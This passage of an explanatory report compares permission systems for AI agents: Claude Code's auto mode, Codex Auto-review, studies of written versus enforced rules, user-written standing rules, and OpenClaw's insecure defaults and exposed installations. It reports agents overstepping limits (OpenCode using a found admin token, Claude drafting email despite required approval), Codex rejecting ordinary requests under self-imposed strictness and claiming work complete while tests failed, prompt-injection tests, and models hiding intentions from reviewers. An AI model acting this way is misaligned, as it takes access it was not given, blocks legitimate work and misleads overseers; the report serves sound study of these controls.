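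People also chose their own mode at that time. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so the manual sessions may have included more work that could cause serious harm. The experiment with testers avoids this problem because the classifier and the testers judged the same commands, which makes it the better evidence despite its artificial setting.

Anthropic also had outside companies test auto mode against deliberate attacks, and reports good results and some improvements. Willison accepts that automatic review is better than asking people to approve actions all day, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and wants more independent confirmation. He would rather have a sandbox by default, because it applies the same limits every time, whereas a model's decisions can vary. Snowflake, whose coding agent CoCo has a similar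 mode, makes the same distinction. It tells customers in *Permission modes* that auto mode isn't a security boundary and that they shouldn't rely on it alone in sensitive environments.

### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released its own automatic reviewer, Auto-review, in April 2026. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI explain that restrictions had frustrated users and created new risks. Some users switched to full access, which removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts. Others approved commands they didn't understand or wrote very broad rules. In the company's internal traffic, a sizeable minority allowed every command beginning with `python`. One configuration file allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex without a sandbox or approval prompts.

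These users worked at a leading AI company, so ignorance of the risk is less likely to explain their broad rules than those of users elsewhere. They behaved much like Claude Code's users, which makes it more likely that the work of answering prompts was the main cause in both cases.

Auto-review keeps the sandbox and changes only who answers when Codex asks to go beyond it. A separate agent decides instead of the user, based on what the user wanted, how risky the action is and what the security policy allows. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions, this agent approved 713 of the 720 requests. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The user would face three interruptions instead of 720, consistent with the reported reduction of roughly 200 times.

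The reviewer approves about 99% of requests, a higher share than Claude Code's users approve, but it denied 90.3% of the simulated overreaching actions in OpenAI's tests. That figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 83%, because OpenAI used simulated cases and Anthropic used real ones.

Codex's reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's classifier. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says that the session summary given to the reviewer normally includes the output of relevant tools. This gives the reviewer more information on which to base its decisions, but also exposes it to whatever text those tools return. If the review fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run. Codex stops the current piece of work after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews.

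Auto-review doesn't check actions inside the sandbox, so an agent may be able to delete useful files in the project's folder without approval. Trębacz and colleagues add that a model hiding its intentions could do harm within the sandbox or make its request look innocent, so they recommend other kinds of monitoring as well. They describe Auto-review as a compromise that doesn't guarantee security.

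OpenAI still advises users to configure the sandbox well. If Auto-review gets too many routine requests, OpenAI recommends that users add the specific folders and commands they need and avoid broad rules, such as one for `python`. Users who skip this work are no longer interrupted for every request, but each review requires an extra model call, which can add to their Codex usage, and the reviewer could make the wrong decision on any of these routine requests.

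### The defaults in late 2026

Auto mode went from an optional preview to Claude Code's usual starting mode in about six months. In March 2026, customers on Anthropic's Team plan could turn it on. In June, Anthropic extended the option to customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft (Anthropic, 2026). From 14 August, new sessions on the Team plan and the main individual plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had set something else. Anthropic also stopped charging users on those plans for the classifier.

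Enterprise customers at first kept the old default, manual approval, to give their administrators time to review the change, but that exemption has ended. According to Anthropic's documentation from November, Claude Code starts in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283, in a terminal and in the code editor VS Code. The new default had arrived by 6 October, when Anthropic's release notes described fixes to problems introduced in the later version 2.1.290. An enterprise still gets manual approval by default if it runs an older version or uses Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Any administrator can choose another default or disable auto mode.

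On 22 October Anthropic said that Enterprise administrators would get an email before auto mode became the default for their organisations. That notice concerns the other Claude apps, not Claude Code. In those apps, auto mode was about to become the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

Codex still asks a person for approval. In September, OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, recommended asking for approval as the starting point for most tasks. Users of the desktop app must enable Auto-review in the settings before they can select it. However, users can no longer choose to be asked as often as before. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, reports that in August OpenAI retired a policy called "untrusted", under which Codex asked about every command that changed something, even if the sandbox already limited that command.

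| | Codex, September 2026 | Claude Code, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | On | Off until the user enables it |
| Commands that need the network | Codex asks the user | The classifier reviews most of them |
| Edits to project files | No prompt | No prompt |
| Who reviews riskier actions | The user | The classifier |
| Main alternative | Auto-review | Manual approval |

Codex's default protects more firmly against damage outside the project, but it interrupts the user whenever a task needs the network. Claude Code's default interrupts less, but it relies on the judgement of a model, which takes into account what the user asked for. A developer who wants both a sandbox and automatic review still has to change a setting in either product.

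Anthropic's switch may have had the least effect on the people who took the most risk. Someone who had already made bypass mode their default kept it, although Claude Code might ask once whether they wanted to change. Someone who starts each session with the bypass option isn't using the default. The new default mainly affected people who had never chosen a mode and were still answering prompts. If the August study is even roughly right, it is probably safer for most of them, but by Anthropic's own account in March, it may be less safe for the few who read every command.

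## Permission rules written in advance

Claude Code and Codex both let users write standing rules, which in principle avoid the weaknesses of prompts and of automatic review. The user decides once, without an agent waiting for an answer, and the software applies that decision every time. But few software projects publish such rules, and people without technical training mostly put off the decision even when they have an easy way to write them.

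### What software projects write down

Many software projects keep configuration files for coding agents alongside their code. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) examined 6,145 of these files from 10,008 public GitHub projects and found that only 31 (0.5%) declared a permission scope, such as a list of the tools an agent may use. Madatha compared them with workflows for GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs such as testing and releasing code. In the same projects, 8,158 of 24,436 workflows (33.39%) declared their permissions.

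This comparison makes the agent files look worse than they are. Many of them are prose guidance on things like how to run the tests, where a permission list would be out of place, whereas a GitHub Actions workflow is a set of instructions for a machine. Workflows also have one standard way to list permissions. Agent products have no common format, so Madatha's program had to search for likely patterns. It found 37 matches, six of which were not permissions, and it may have missed others. The agent files were also newer, with a median age of four months against 17 for the workflows, and developers can keep permissions in personal settings they never publish. Madatha, who is proposing a tool for governing these files, calls the figure indicative.

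Declared permissions can also be too broad. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* reports that GitHub workflows nearly always have more privilege than they need, so many of those that declare their permissions probably declare too many.

Galster, Abubakar and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, give clearer evidence because they separate the types of file. They checked about 32,600 established open-source projects in February 2026 and found 2,853 with files for at least one coding agent. Of these, 90.6% had context files, which are prose documents that the agent reads at the start of a session, and many had nothing else. Settings files can hold enforceable permissions, and hooks are scripts that can stop an action before it happens. Neither appeared in more than 20% of the projects that used Claude Code, Copilot or Cursor. Settings files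 were common only for Google's Gemini, at 62.3%, and they don't always contain permissions.

Galster and colleagues suggest that developers rarely use the more advanced mechanisms because these are new and take more effort to configure. They didn't ask the developers. The explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because a context file takes effort too, and most of these projects had written one. A good context file improves the agent's work from the first session, but whoever writes a permission rule may never find out that it helped, because it mostly prevents something that might never have happened.

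Some of the enforceable rules that projects publish are very broad. Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), in *Scanning the Harness*, examined 2,660 public projects with at least two types of agent configuration. They found 67 with a rule that let the agent run almost any code, such as `Bash(python:*)`, which many Claude Code users also write for themselves. That is 2.5% of the projects, or 12.6% of the 533 that had settings files or hooks. The share may be higher still among projects with a list of allowed commands, since some of the 533 had no such list. Even that share may be lower than the one among Claude Code users in general, because developers may be more careful with rules that their colleagues will see, or may keep the broad ones in private files.

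Even specialists can find it hard to tell what a rule permits. Kapner and colleagues, most of whom work at the software company Red Hat, at first included rules for `find` in their findings because the command, which searches for files, can also run other programs. A second program they used to check their scanner classified these rules the same way. The team withdrew 62 findings after Claude Code's documentation showed that such a rule doesn't cover running other programs.

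Written guidance also needs upkeep. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), by dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, covers the main context file in each of 100 popular projects. In 24 projects, nobody had changed the file since creating it, though work on the code had continued. Other teams had revised theirs more than ten times. The researchers also confirmed contradictory instructions in 16 files. One had instructions to put new components in one folder and, a few lines later, in a different one. Anthropic warns that when two rules conflict, Claude may pick one arbitrarily.

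Some teams didn't write this text themselves. About 10% of the configuration files in Madatha's collection, counting agent files and workflows together, were exact copies of a file in another independent project. Like downloading a ready-made MongoDB package, copying a file saves effort but also passes on whatever the first author decided or overlooked.

### A written request and an enforced rule

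A deployer can write "never use an administrator's password" in a context file, which the model reads and usually follows. A program outside the model can enforce the same rule by refusing any request that carries such a password. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tried to measure the difference between the two approaches.

Dhuri wrote a 278-word file of rules and tested four coding agents on small programs for payments, insurance claims, scheduling and access control. The agents were Claude Code, Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, and OpenCode with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In some runs the agents had no file, in some they had the rules file, and in the rest they had a neutral file of about the same length with no checkable rules.

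Three of the agents also faced temptations, and Dhuri added a relevant rule to the file for these runs. In one set of tasks, the approved way to reach a service failed, while an old route marked "do not use" was still available. In another, a file that the task didn't require contained a powerful access token. In a third, a document or message contained an instruction to send the agent's own token to an unfamiliar address. Both the runs with no file and the runs with the rules file had a gate between the agent and the service, which was a simple program with a list of forbidden requests and no model.

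An agent attempted something forbidden in five of the 90 runs behind the gate, three without the rules file and two with it. OpenCode was the agent in all five, and the gate blocked every forbidden request. Forbidden requests reached the service in seven of the 45 runs that had the neutral file and no gate.

These results can't show whether the rules file makes an agent safer. Dhuri meant to run all three conditions without the gate, but a script error left it on in the conditions with no file and with the rules file. The difference of three attempts against two is also far too small to mean anything. Each agent attempted each task once per condition, and the vendors' own permission prompts were off. Dhuri alone judged the agents' messages, and did some of the judging after learning which condition each message came from. The gate's perfect record is unsurprising because Dhuri knew every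 forbidden request in advance and could list it, which a company often can't do.

One result suggests the written rules influenced behaviour. In all five runs without the file, OpenCode used the powerful token it had found, and with the neutral file it did so in four of five. With a rule against using credentials that weren't meant for the task, the token never reached the service. But in one of those five runs, OpenCode sent an administrator's token to a forbidden route, and only the gate stopped it. If the pattern holds in larger tests, a written request reduces bad attempts and an enforced rule blocks the rest.

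The rules file also did some harm. One line required an idempotency key for any operation that someone might repeat. The key is a unique label that lets a server recognise a repeated request and avoid, for example, paying a refund twice. Other lines required the agent to do exactly what the task specified and to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. Codex added the key to operations that the tasks hadn't mentioned, and the programs then rejected ordinary requests without one. Its score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. In 11 of 36 steps, it reported that the job was complete when more than half of the hidden tests failed.

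The other three agents read the same file and lost less than 2.5 points. Dhuri hadn't planned for the rules to conflict and accepts that Codex's reading was defensible. So prose rules, like enforced ones, can block legitimate work, and whether they do can depend on which agent reads them. An enforced rule can be just as badly written, but it blocks the same requests from every agent and leaves a record of each refusal.

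### Yan's experiment with standing rules

Few people who use an agent for email, travel or shopping could write a rule for shell commands. In August 2026 Yan tested a much simpler kind of rule with 113 adults in the United States, none of whom worked in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions, including sorting an inbox, getting to the airport and finishing the plans for a trip. Eleven of the actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for what the user had requested. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the request.

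Each participant used one of three designs:

- **Approval of every action.** The participant allowed or denied all 18.
- **Automatic review.** A model had assessed each action before the study. It let eight of the necessary actions run and referred the other ten, including all the overreach, to the participant.
- **Standing rules.** Before the day began, the participant chose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five necessary actions, such as checking the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

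A person made the final decision on every overreach action in that group. The reviewing model in this study never blocked anything itself, unlike Claude Code's auto mode.

| | Approval of every action | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
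| Total time, including writing rules | 142.1 seconds | 120.0 seconds | 128.8 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than those with automatic review (3.2 to 25.8). All three groups allowed most of the necessary actions, so the rules group didn't get more useful work done by blocking less.

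The rules group had 7.1 fewer prompts per person than the group that approved everything, but the participants' own choices removed only about two of those prompts. The other five disappeared because actions outside the categories ran automatically, whatever rules people wrote. A designer could have removed those five without asking the user for any rules.

Total time fell by about 13 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yan expects rules to save more time over a longer period, because people write them once and avoid prompts every day. The figures partly support this. Participants in the rules group each spent about 98 seconds answering prompts and roughly 31 seconds writing rules. If a second day were just like the first, they would need only the 98 seconds, compared with 142 for people approving everything. Most of that saving would again come from the five actions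 that nobody had to write a rule about.

### Why people chose "ask"

The 35 people in the rules group wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "Ask me first". Only the other 26 settled a decision in advance: 10 allowed a category and 16 forbade one. Sixteen people chose "Ask me first" for all four categories.

They had good reason to do so, because the categories were broad. The "spending money" category covered both the ride to the airport, which the user had requested, and a 25-dollar lounge pass, which the user hadn't, so allowing or forbidding the category would have applied to both. The shoe shop's refund rule avoids this problem by requiring approval only above 50 dollars, but Yan's participants couldn't set an amount, name a recipient or make an exception.

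Before the simulated day, Yan had asked everyone about two examples in each category. In the rules group, people answered the two examples differently in 66 cases, and in 53 of those they chose "ask" as the rule, as we would expect if they wanted finer distinctions than the rules allowed. But in another 22 cases they answered "automatically" twice or "never" twice, and they chose the matching rule in only 11 of those. In nearly all the rest they chose "ask", so some people avoided a firm rule even when both their answers matched one.

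People were also reluctant to choose "never" for private information. Ten chose it, two chose "automatically" and 23 chose "ask". Every action in that category was overreach, so "never" would have blocked all of it without interfering with the task. But they couldn't have known in advance what would come up that day, and an assistant might well have a good reason to check a bank balance.

Writing the rules took only about half a minute. The hard part was deciding about cases that hadn't happened yet, and the seemingly cautious choice, "Ask", only postpones that decision. Administrators who granted too much access had a related problem, since they often didn't know which narrow permission would work. Software could help with both problems by suggesting specific rules. For example, Yan proposes that after someone has approved several messages to the same person, the assistant should offer a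 rule for that recipient and keep asking about new ones.

### Why the rules gave less protection

Choosing "ask" doesn't by itself explain why the rules group blocked so little, because the other two groups decided on every overreach action at a prompt. The rules group faced 245 overreach actions, seven per person. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these, and "automatically" rules let 15 run. The other 199 led to prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. Had they approved prompts at the same rate as the group that saw every action, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than that group did.

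The rules group approved a larger share of all seven overreach actions:

| Overreach action | Approval of every action | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add 12-dollar travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
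| Post publicly about travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a 25-dollar lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Part of the difference comes from who saw each prompt. People who strongly objected to an assistant reading their messages could forbid it, so those who still got the prompt were probably more relaxed about it. But this can't explain the whole gap. Even if participants would have refused every overreach action that their rules blocked, they would have approved 133 of 245, or 54%, compared with 40% and 46% in the other groups.

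Approval fatigue is also a poor explanation, because the group with the most prompts approved the smallest share of them, though a day of 18 actions is probably too short to make anyone very tired. People may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the danger, or they may have taken each prompt as a sign that the assistant was behaving properly. Yan didn't collect their reasons, so these are guesses.

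Participants reported feeling similarly in control under all three designs. A company that asks customers whether they feel in control of their agent will therefore learn little about how well its permission system protects them.

Some of the approvals may have been sensible. Yan counted an action as overreach if nobody had asked for it, but a traveller can be glad to be offered insurance they forgot to request. Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport. But participants also approved 24 of the 56 overreach prompts about actions they themselves had earlier said the assistant should never take.

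The comparison has weaknesses too. Yan first assigned people at random, then recruited more for the rules group alone to bring its size closer to the others. Among the original participants the gaps were larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, but only 16 of those people had written rules. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the gap with approving every action was still statistically reliable, but the gap with automatic review was not. The designs also differed in several ways, so the study can't isolate the effect of writing your own rules. It also didn't put anyone's real money or messages at risk.

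A real product would also have to work out which category each tool belongs to. Yan fixed the categories by hand for the experiment but separately tested a model that assigned them from each tool's name and description. With a simulated "never" rule for each type of action, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. When it referred uncertain cases to the user, the misses fell to 11%, but unnecessary interruptions rose to 7%. Plain-language rules are easy to write partly because a model does the difficult work of applying them, sometimes wrongly.

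### Designs that reduce the user's work

Researchers have proposed many other ways to set an agent's permissions. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 systems published between 2024 and 2026 and found that 12 were designed to reduce the work of specifying rules. The table compares these with two approaches that leave more of the work to the user.

| Design | What the user does | What the design gives up |
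|---|---|---|
| Plain-language rules (six systems) | Describes the limits in ordinary words | Certainty that the software will interpret them correctly |
| Predicted rules (five systems) | States only the task, and software infers the limits | Direct control over the limits |
| Rules learned from past choices (one system) | Makes a few decisions for the software to learn from | Reliability when a new case differs from the old ones |
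| Structured rules, as in Progent | Writes rules in a fixed format | Ease of use |
| Decisions during the task, as in PRUDENTIA | Answers prompts as they arise | The user's time |

Suppose the shoe shop writes, "Never send customer details outside the company." The payment company needs a customer's name to process a refund, so the software has to decide whether the payment company counts as outside. A structured rule listing the payment company's address would settle this, but someone at the shop would have to know the address and learn the format. If the system predicts the rule from the task, the shop doesn't have to write anything, but nobody has clearly decided whether the payment company may have the name.

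Besides low effort, Michael and Roesner looked for formal specifications and deterministic enforcement. A formal specification is precise enough for software to check the rules for certain errors. With deterministic enforcement, the same request always gets the same answer because no model makes the decision. Of the 12 systems that reduce effort, they credit five with deterministic enforcement and two with formal specifications, but none with both. However, they list one system, FORGE, under all three headings, so it may be an exception. In FORGE, a model translates the user's plain-language policy into precise rules, which ordinary software then enforces. This avoids relying on a model for every action, but a mistake in the translation would affect every later decision.

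MiniScope automates some of the work of applying least privilege by using mathematical optimisation to find the smallest set of privileges a task needs. IsolateGPT and GAAP prompt the user and apply the answer to later requests, so the user need not answer the same question again. Reusing answers this way has the same drawback as "don't ask again" in Claude Code.

Changing permissions gets less attention than setting them up. Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Another two adjust their rules based on what the user approves or refuses, but offer no way to undo this. Any of these shortcomings would soon cause trouble for the shoe shop, because its refund rules change every Christmas.

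The survey compares designs, and Michael and Roesner didn't measure how much time any of them saves. Yan's results are a reason for caution, because a system can cut the number of prompts by 40% without clearly saving time or making the user safer.

### What commercial agents offered in mid-2026

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial products in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork (Anthropic's desktop agent), Codex, and ChatGPT in chat and agent modes. These did better than most of the research systems at letting users change permissions over time. But they mostly offered a choice between frequent prompts and automatic decisions that the user could barely see or adjust.

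ChatGPT's chat and agent modes were at opposite extremes. Chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. Agent mode, which controls a web browser on OpenAI's servers, had no permission settings for the browser, so it could open Gmail without the approval that chat mode would have required.

The Claude chatbot gave users three options for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". It created an email draft without asking even with "Needs approval" selected. When the researchers questioned it, Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. A user who wanted to approve every draft had no setting that guaranteed it, short of blocking the action altogether, though a draft does little harm and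 many people would be glad to skip that prompt.

Claude Cowork made it difficult to revoke a permission. Once a user let it read or delete files in a folder, that session kept the access, even if the user closed it and returned later. A new session started without the permission, but the old one stayed in the app's history. The researchers found no way to withdraw the access permanently except through the operating system, where possible, or by uninstalling the app.

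Automatic review was more visible in Codex, where it had its own setting, but that setting applied to every tool in the session. Someone who was happy for a model to approve calendar changes but wanted to check each outgoing email personally had to choose one method for both.

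## OpenClaw and the settings its users left off

OpenClaw is a free, open-source personal assistant that people install on their own computer or a rented server. It leaves nearly all of the agent's limits to the user, whereas the vendors of Codex and Claude Cowork set many of them. When OpenClaw became very popular in early 2026, its strongest protections were optional.

### What OpenClaw can reach

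The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger launched the assistant as Clawdbot. According to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, it became Moltbot on 27 January 2026, after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and OpenClaw by the end of that week.

A user sends OpenClaw requests through a messaging app such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack, and it carries them out on the computer where it runs. It can read and write files, run shell commands, control a web browser and install extensions from ClawHub, a public marketplace. People also connect it to their email, calendars and smart-home devices. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) reports that OpenClaw collected over 250,000 GitHub stars, a kind of public bookmark, within four months of launch, faster than any other project on the site.

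The central program is called the gateway. It receives messages, holds the settings and passes the agent's actions to its tools. In early 2026 it had three main protections:

- **Gateway login.** Anyone who connects to the gateway must supply a password or a secret token. This limits who can give the agent orders, but not what the agent can do.
- **Command restrictions.** The user can block all shell commands, allow only those on a list, or allow everything. A separate setting determines whether OpenClaw asks for approval never, only for unlisted commands, or every time.
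- **A sandbox.** The agent's tools run in a container, away from the user's own files.

OpenClaw's developers designed these protections for one trusted user. If the shoe shop let customers message an OpenClaw agent that could issue refunds, every customer could use the same permissions. The developers advise companies to run a shared agent on its own machine, with its own accounts, and only for people who trust each other.

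### From approval prompts to "YOLO mode"

OpenClaw's sandbox was off by default. Auth0, a company that sells login software, told readers that turning it on took only a couple of lines in the configuration file. The gateway, however, accepted connections only from its own machine by default and would not start with outside access unless the user had set up a login, according to a tutorial from the Chinese learning community Datawhale.

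The early default for commands is less clear. The sample settings in OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* (2026), a January guide, blocked commands on the user's real computer unless a rule for a particular agent allowed them. If a command needed approval and no approval screen was available, the default was to refuse it. But *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a March version whose default configuration let the model call tools without any second check. The January rules covered an agent leaving its sandbox to act on the real computer, so they may not have applied in the same way to someone who had no sandbox.

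OpenClaw released version 2026.4.2 at the start of April. According to the release notes, commands on the user's computer would run in "YOLO mode" by default, with every command allowed and no prompts (OpenClaw, 2026). MongoDB, Amazon, Microsoft and Snowflake, by contrast, had all made their defaults stricter.

The developers still used some safe defaults. The previous version, 2026.3.31, blocked the installation of an extension if a scan found dangerous code or failed to finish (OpenClaw, 2026). That check affects users only when they install something, whereas approval prompts can interrupt every task.

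Zhang and colleagues cite a GitHub report, issue 58259, from a user who spent 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals and downgraded as a result. At 30 seconds per prompt, that would be 40 to 60 prompts a day. This is one person's estimate, taken here from the researchers' one-sentence summary, so it doesn't show what a typical user experienced. The user probably wrote the report shortly before the default changed, because GitHub numbers reports in order and 58259 falls among the numbers of the problems that version 2026.4.2 fixed. The timing suggests a connection, but the release notes don't give a reason for the change.

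Zhang and colleagues found 14 reports of failures in OpenClaw's approval system. In one, a user chose "Always Allow" for `whoami`, a harmless command that prints the name of the current account. OpenClaw instead added the shell itself to the allowed list, which let the agent run any command. The user had tried to approve something narrow, unlike Claude Code users who write a broad rule such as `python:*` themselves.

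By May, OpenClaw's documentation described the new default as "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself". A command called `openclaw security audit` checks an installation for risky settings and can repair some of them, such as loose file permissions or group chats open to everyone. It warns about unrestricted commands but does not automatically restrict them.

### Configuration files on GitHub

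On 27 April 2026, Zhang and colleagues collected every OpenClaw configuration file they could find through GitHub's public search. They found 104 files in 88 projects. After removing duplicates, they had 82 readable files. Many were templates for other people to copy. The most informative were 36 backups of settings someone had used.

| Type of file | Number | Restricted commands | Sandbox on | Gateway login set |
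|---|---|---|---|---|
| All readable files | 82 | 3 | 0 | 51 |
| Backups of real setups | 36 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Active deployments | 14 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Community templates for Docker | 7 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The sample is small, and people who publish their settings may be unusual. Even if the backups were a random sample, finding none with restricted commands would be compatible with a true share of up to 9.7%.

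The files also don't show every protection. According to its January guide, OpenClaw kept command approvals in a separate file, `exec-approvals.json`, so a user who restricted commands only there would look unrestricted in the survey. A login token can also be stored in a separate secrets file, which might explain why only two of the 14 active deployments appeared to have one.

The sandbox result has a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues write that they looked for the setting `tools.sandbox`, but OpenClaw's May documentation lists the sandbox options under `agents.defaults.sandbox`. If they searched only for `tools.sandbox`, they could have missed sandboxes that users had turned on. The survey is good evidence that few of these users configured the stronger protections in the obvious place, but weaker evidence that nobody used them.

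The gateway required a login before accepting outside connections, so some of the 29 people with a login probably set one just to get the program working. Nothing comparable forced them to restrict commands or turn on the sandbox. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these 29 people had thought about security and protected the wrong thing, which may give them too much credit. RavenDB's developers had proposed the same kind of login requirement for databases, and the OpenClaw survey is modest evidence that it works.

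The simplest explanation for the sandbox being off is that it was off by default and people left it that way. Command restrictions are harder to interpret because the default changed less than four weeks before the survey, and a backup could have been made before or after the change. Someone who had never touched the setting might have seen prompts in March and none in April.

Effort alone doesn't explain the results well, because an easy preset was available. By 21 February, the documentation of OpenClaw (2026) included a "Hardened baseline in 60 seconds", a block of settings that users could paste into their configuration. It kept the gateway on the local machine, required a token and blocked all shell commands. Yet two months later none of the 36 backups had a command restriction in the main file, though some may have been older than the preset.

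The preset also blocked access to files and automation tools. A person who installed OpenClaw to sort their downloads or run a nightly job couldn't use it for that unless they turned those tools back on one at a time. Adapting the preset takes much longer than the minute needed to paste it in. Users may therefore have left the preset off because they wanted more capability, because finding settings between fully open and nearly useless was too much work, or both.

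Ignorance probably matters more among OpenClaw's users than among the programmers who use Claude Code. Zheng and colleagues argue that users without technical training often don't know the risk, which setting would reduce it, or how to change that setting. They base this on earlier research into other software and didn't test it on OpenClaw's users.

OpenClaw users could find security advice on Reddit. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) examined more than 25,000 Reddit posts about OpenClaw from January to July 2026. They identified 162 that described a concrete security concern, less than 1% of the total. The replies contained 543 suggestions for reducing the risk, including narrower access, isolation and human approval. One post described a setup with a gateway open to the network, a disabled sandbox and passwords stored as plain text.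 But people post about what interests or worries them, so the low share of security posts doesn't show how many users had secured their agents.

### How many installations were on the internet

Security companies began counting exposed installations in the last week of January. They scanned the internet for OpenClaw's control page, which a user opens in a browser to manage the agent. An attacker can find any page that a scanner can, but may still need a token to use it.

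Censys saw the number of exposed OpenClaw instances rise from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week. Cruz's *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* reports a count by another security company, Bitsight. A third, SecurityScorecard, used two methods, which Techzine describes in *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable*. SiliconANGLE (2026) covered SecurityScorecard's results on 9 February. Soon afterwards, a news article gave a much larger figure from the company in its headline, *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*.

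| Date in 2026 | Who counted | Method | Installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | Searched for two titles of the control page | 21,639 |
| 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight, reported by Cruz | Counted those seen during the period | Over 30,000 |
| Early February | SecurityScorecard, reported by Techzine | Searched for the page's title | 24,034 |
| By 9 February | SecurityScorecard, reported by Techzine | Matched the page's browser icon | 40,214 |
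| February, soon after the report | SecurityScorecard | Running count | Over 135,000 |

The table does not reliably show growth. SecurityScorecard's count rose by two-thirds between its first search and its finished report, but it had changed methods in between. The two title searches are the most comparable, and they differ by only 11%. Censys may also have missed some installations because it searched for the names Clawdbot and Moltbot just as the project was being renamed OpenClaw. The 40,214 installations were at 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, so a count of addresses would have been almost a third lower.

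Adoption was certainly growing. Jeremy Turner of SecurityScorecard said in the company's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* that exposure usually falls after a first scan, as owners fix the problem, but that OpenClaw's kept rising as more people installed it. But new users can hardly account for a jump from 40,000 to 135,000 exposed installations within days. SecurityScorecard may have widened its search or counted some installations more than once.

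We can't work out from these counts what share of users left their agent exposed. Zhang and colleagues report more than 40,000 active installations in April, based on the project's own usage data. SecurityScorecard found more than three times that number exposed in February, so the two were clearly counting different things.

Censys found that most of the exposed installations it saw still required a token, whereas the open MongoDB databases of 2015 had no password. Zheng and colleagues recount that in March the security journalist Brian Krebs found hundreds of installations leaking their full configuration, including passwords and keys. That is serious for the people affected, but hundreds is far fewer than 40,000.

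A login doesn't help much if the software behind it has a known flaw. SecurityScorecard judged that attackers could take over 12,812 of the 40,214 installations, about 32%. OpenClaw had released fixes on 29 January, but most of the installations were running older versions. One of the flaws let attackers steal the login token through a malicious link even when the gateway accepted only local connections, so users who had kept every network default were still at risk until they updated.

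### Whether users inherited the exposure

SecurityScorecard blamed the default settings, Techzine reports. It said OpenClaw listened on every network connection of the machine, including any that led to the internet, when it should have listened only to the machine itself. But Censys described the default as local, as did a security advisory for versions up to 2026.2.9 in a database run by GitLab. If they are right, users opened the gateway themselves rather than inheriting the exposure from the defaults.

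According to OpenClaw's security documentation from October 2026, an ordinary installation accepts connections only from its own machine by default, while the ready-made container images also accept outside connections. An older version of the Docker guide already listed `lan`, the setting that opens the gateway to the network, as the default for containers.

A container behaves like a separate computer, so a gateway that accepts connections only from its own machine can't be reached from outside the container. Even the user's browser, running on the same laptop, can't open the control page. OpenClaw's *Docker networking, providers, and storage* states that the setup script therefore selects the open setting, `lan`.

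At an earlier stage, the image itself listened locally "for security" if a user started it without the script. A code change titled *docs(gateway): document Docker bridge networking and loopback bind caveat* added a warning that this made the gateway unreachable under Docker's normal networking. The instructions were to share the computer's own network with the container, or to switch to `lan` and set a login. These users had to open the gateway before they could use it, as many MongoDB customers had to open their databases.

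SecurityScorecard's claim therefore holds for installations made with the Docker script but not for ordinary ones. Even with that script, the open setting doesn't by itself put the agent on the internet. A home router will usually block connections from strangers, but a rented server often has a public address and may have no firewall. Many of the exposed installations were on rented servers. Censys found at least 30% on Alibaba's cloud, and SecurityScorecard found 45%.

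People who installed OpenClaw normally on such a server must have opened the gateway themselves or followed instructions that opened it. OpenClaw recommended using an SSH tunnel, an encrypted link that users set up from their own computers. Changing `loopback` to `lan` takes a one-word edit and lets the page open from any device. Saving effort is a plausible reason for their choice, though nobody seems to have asked them.

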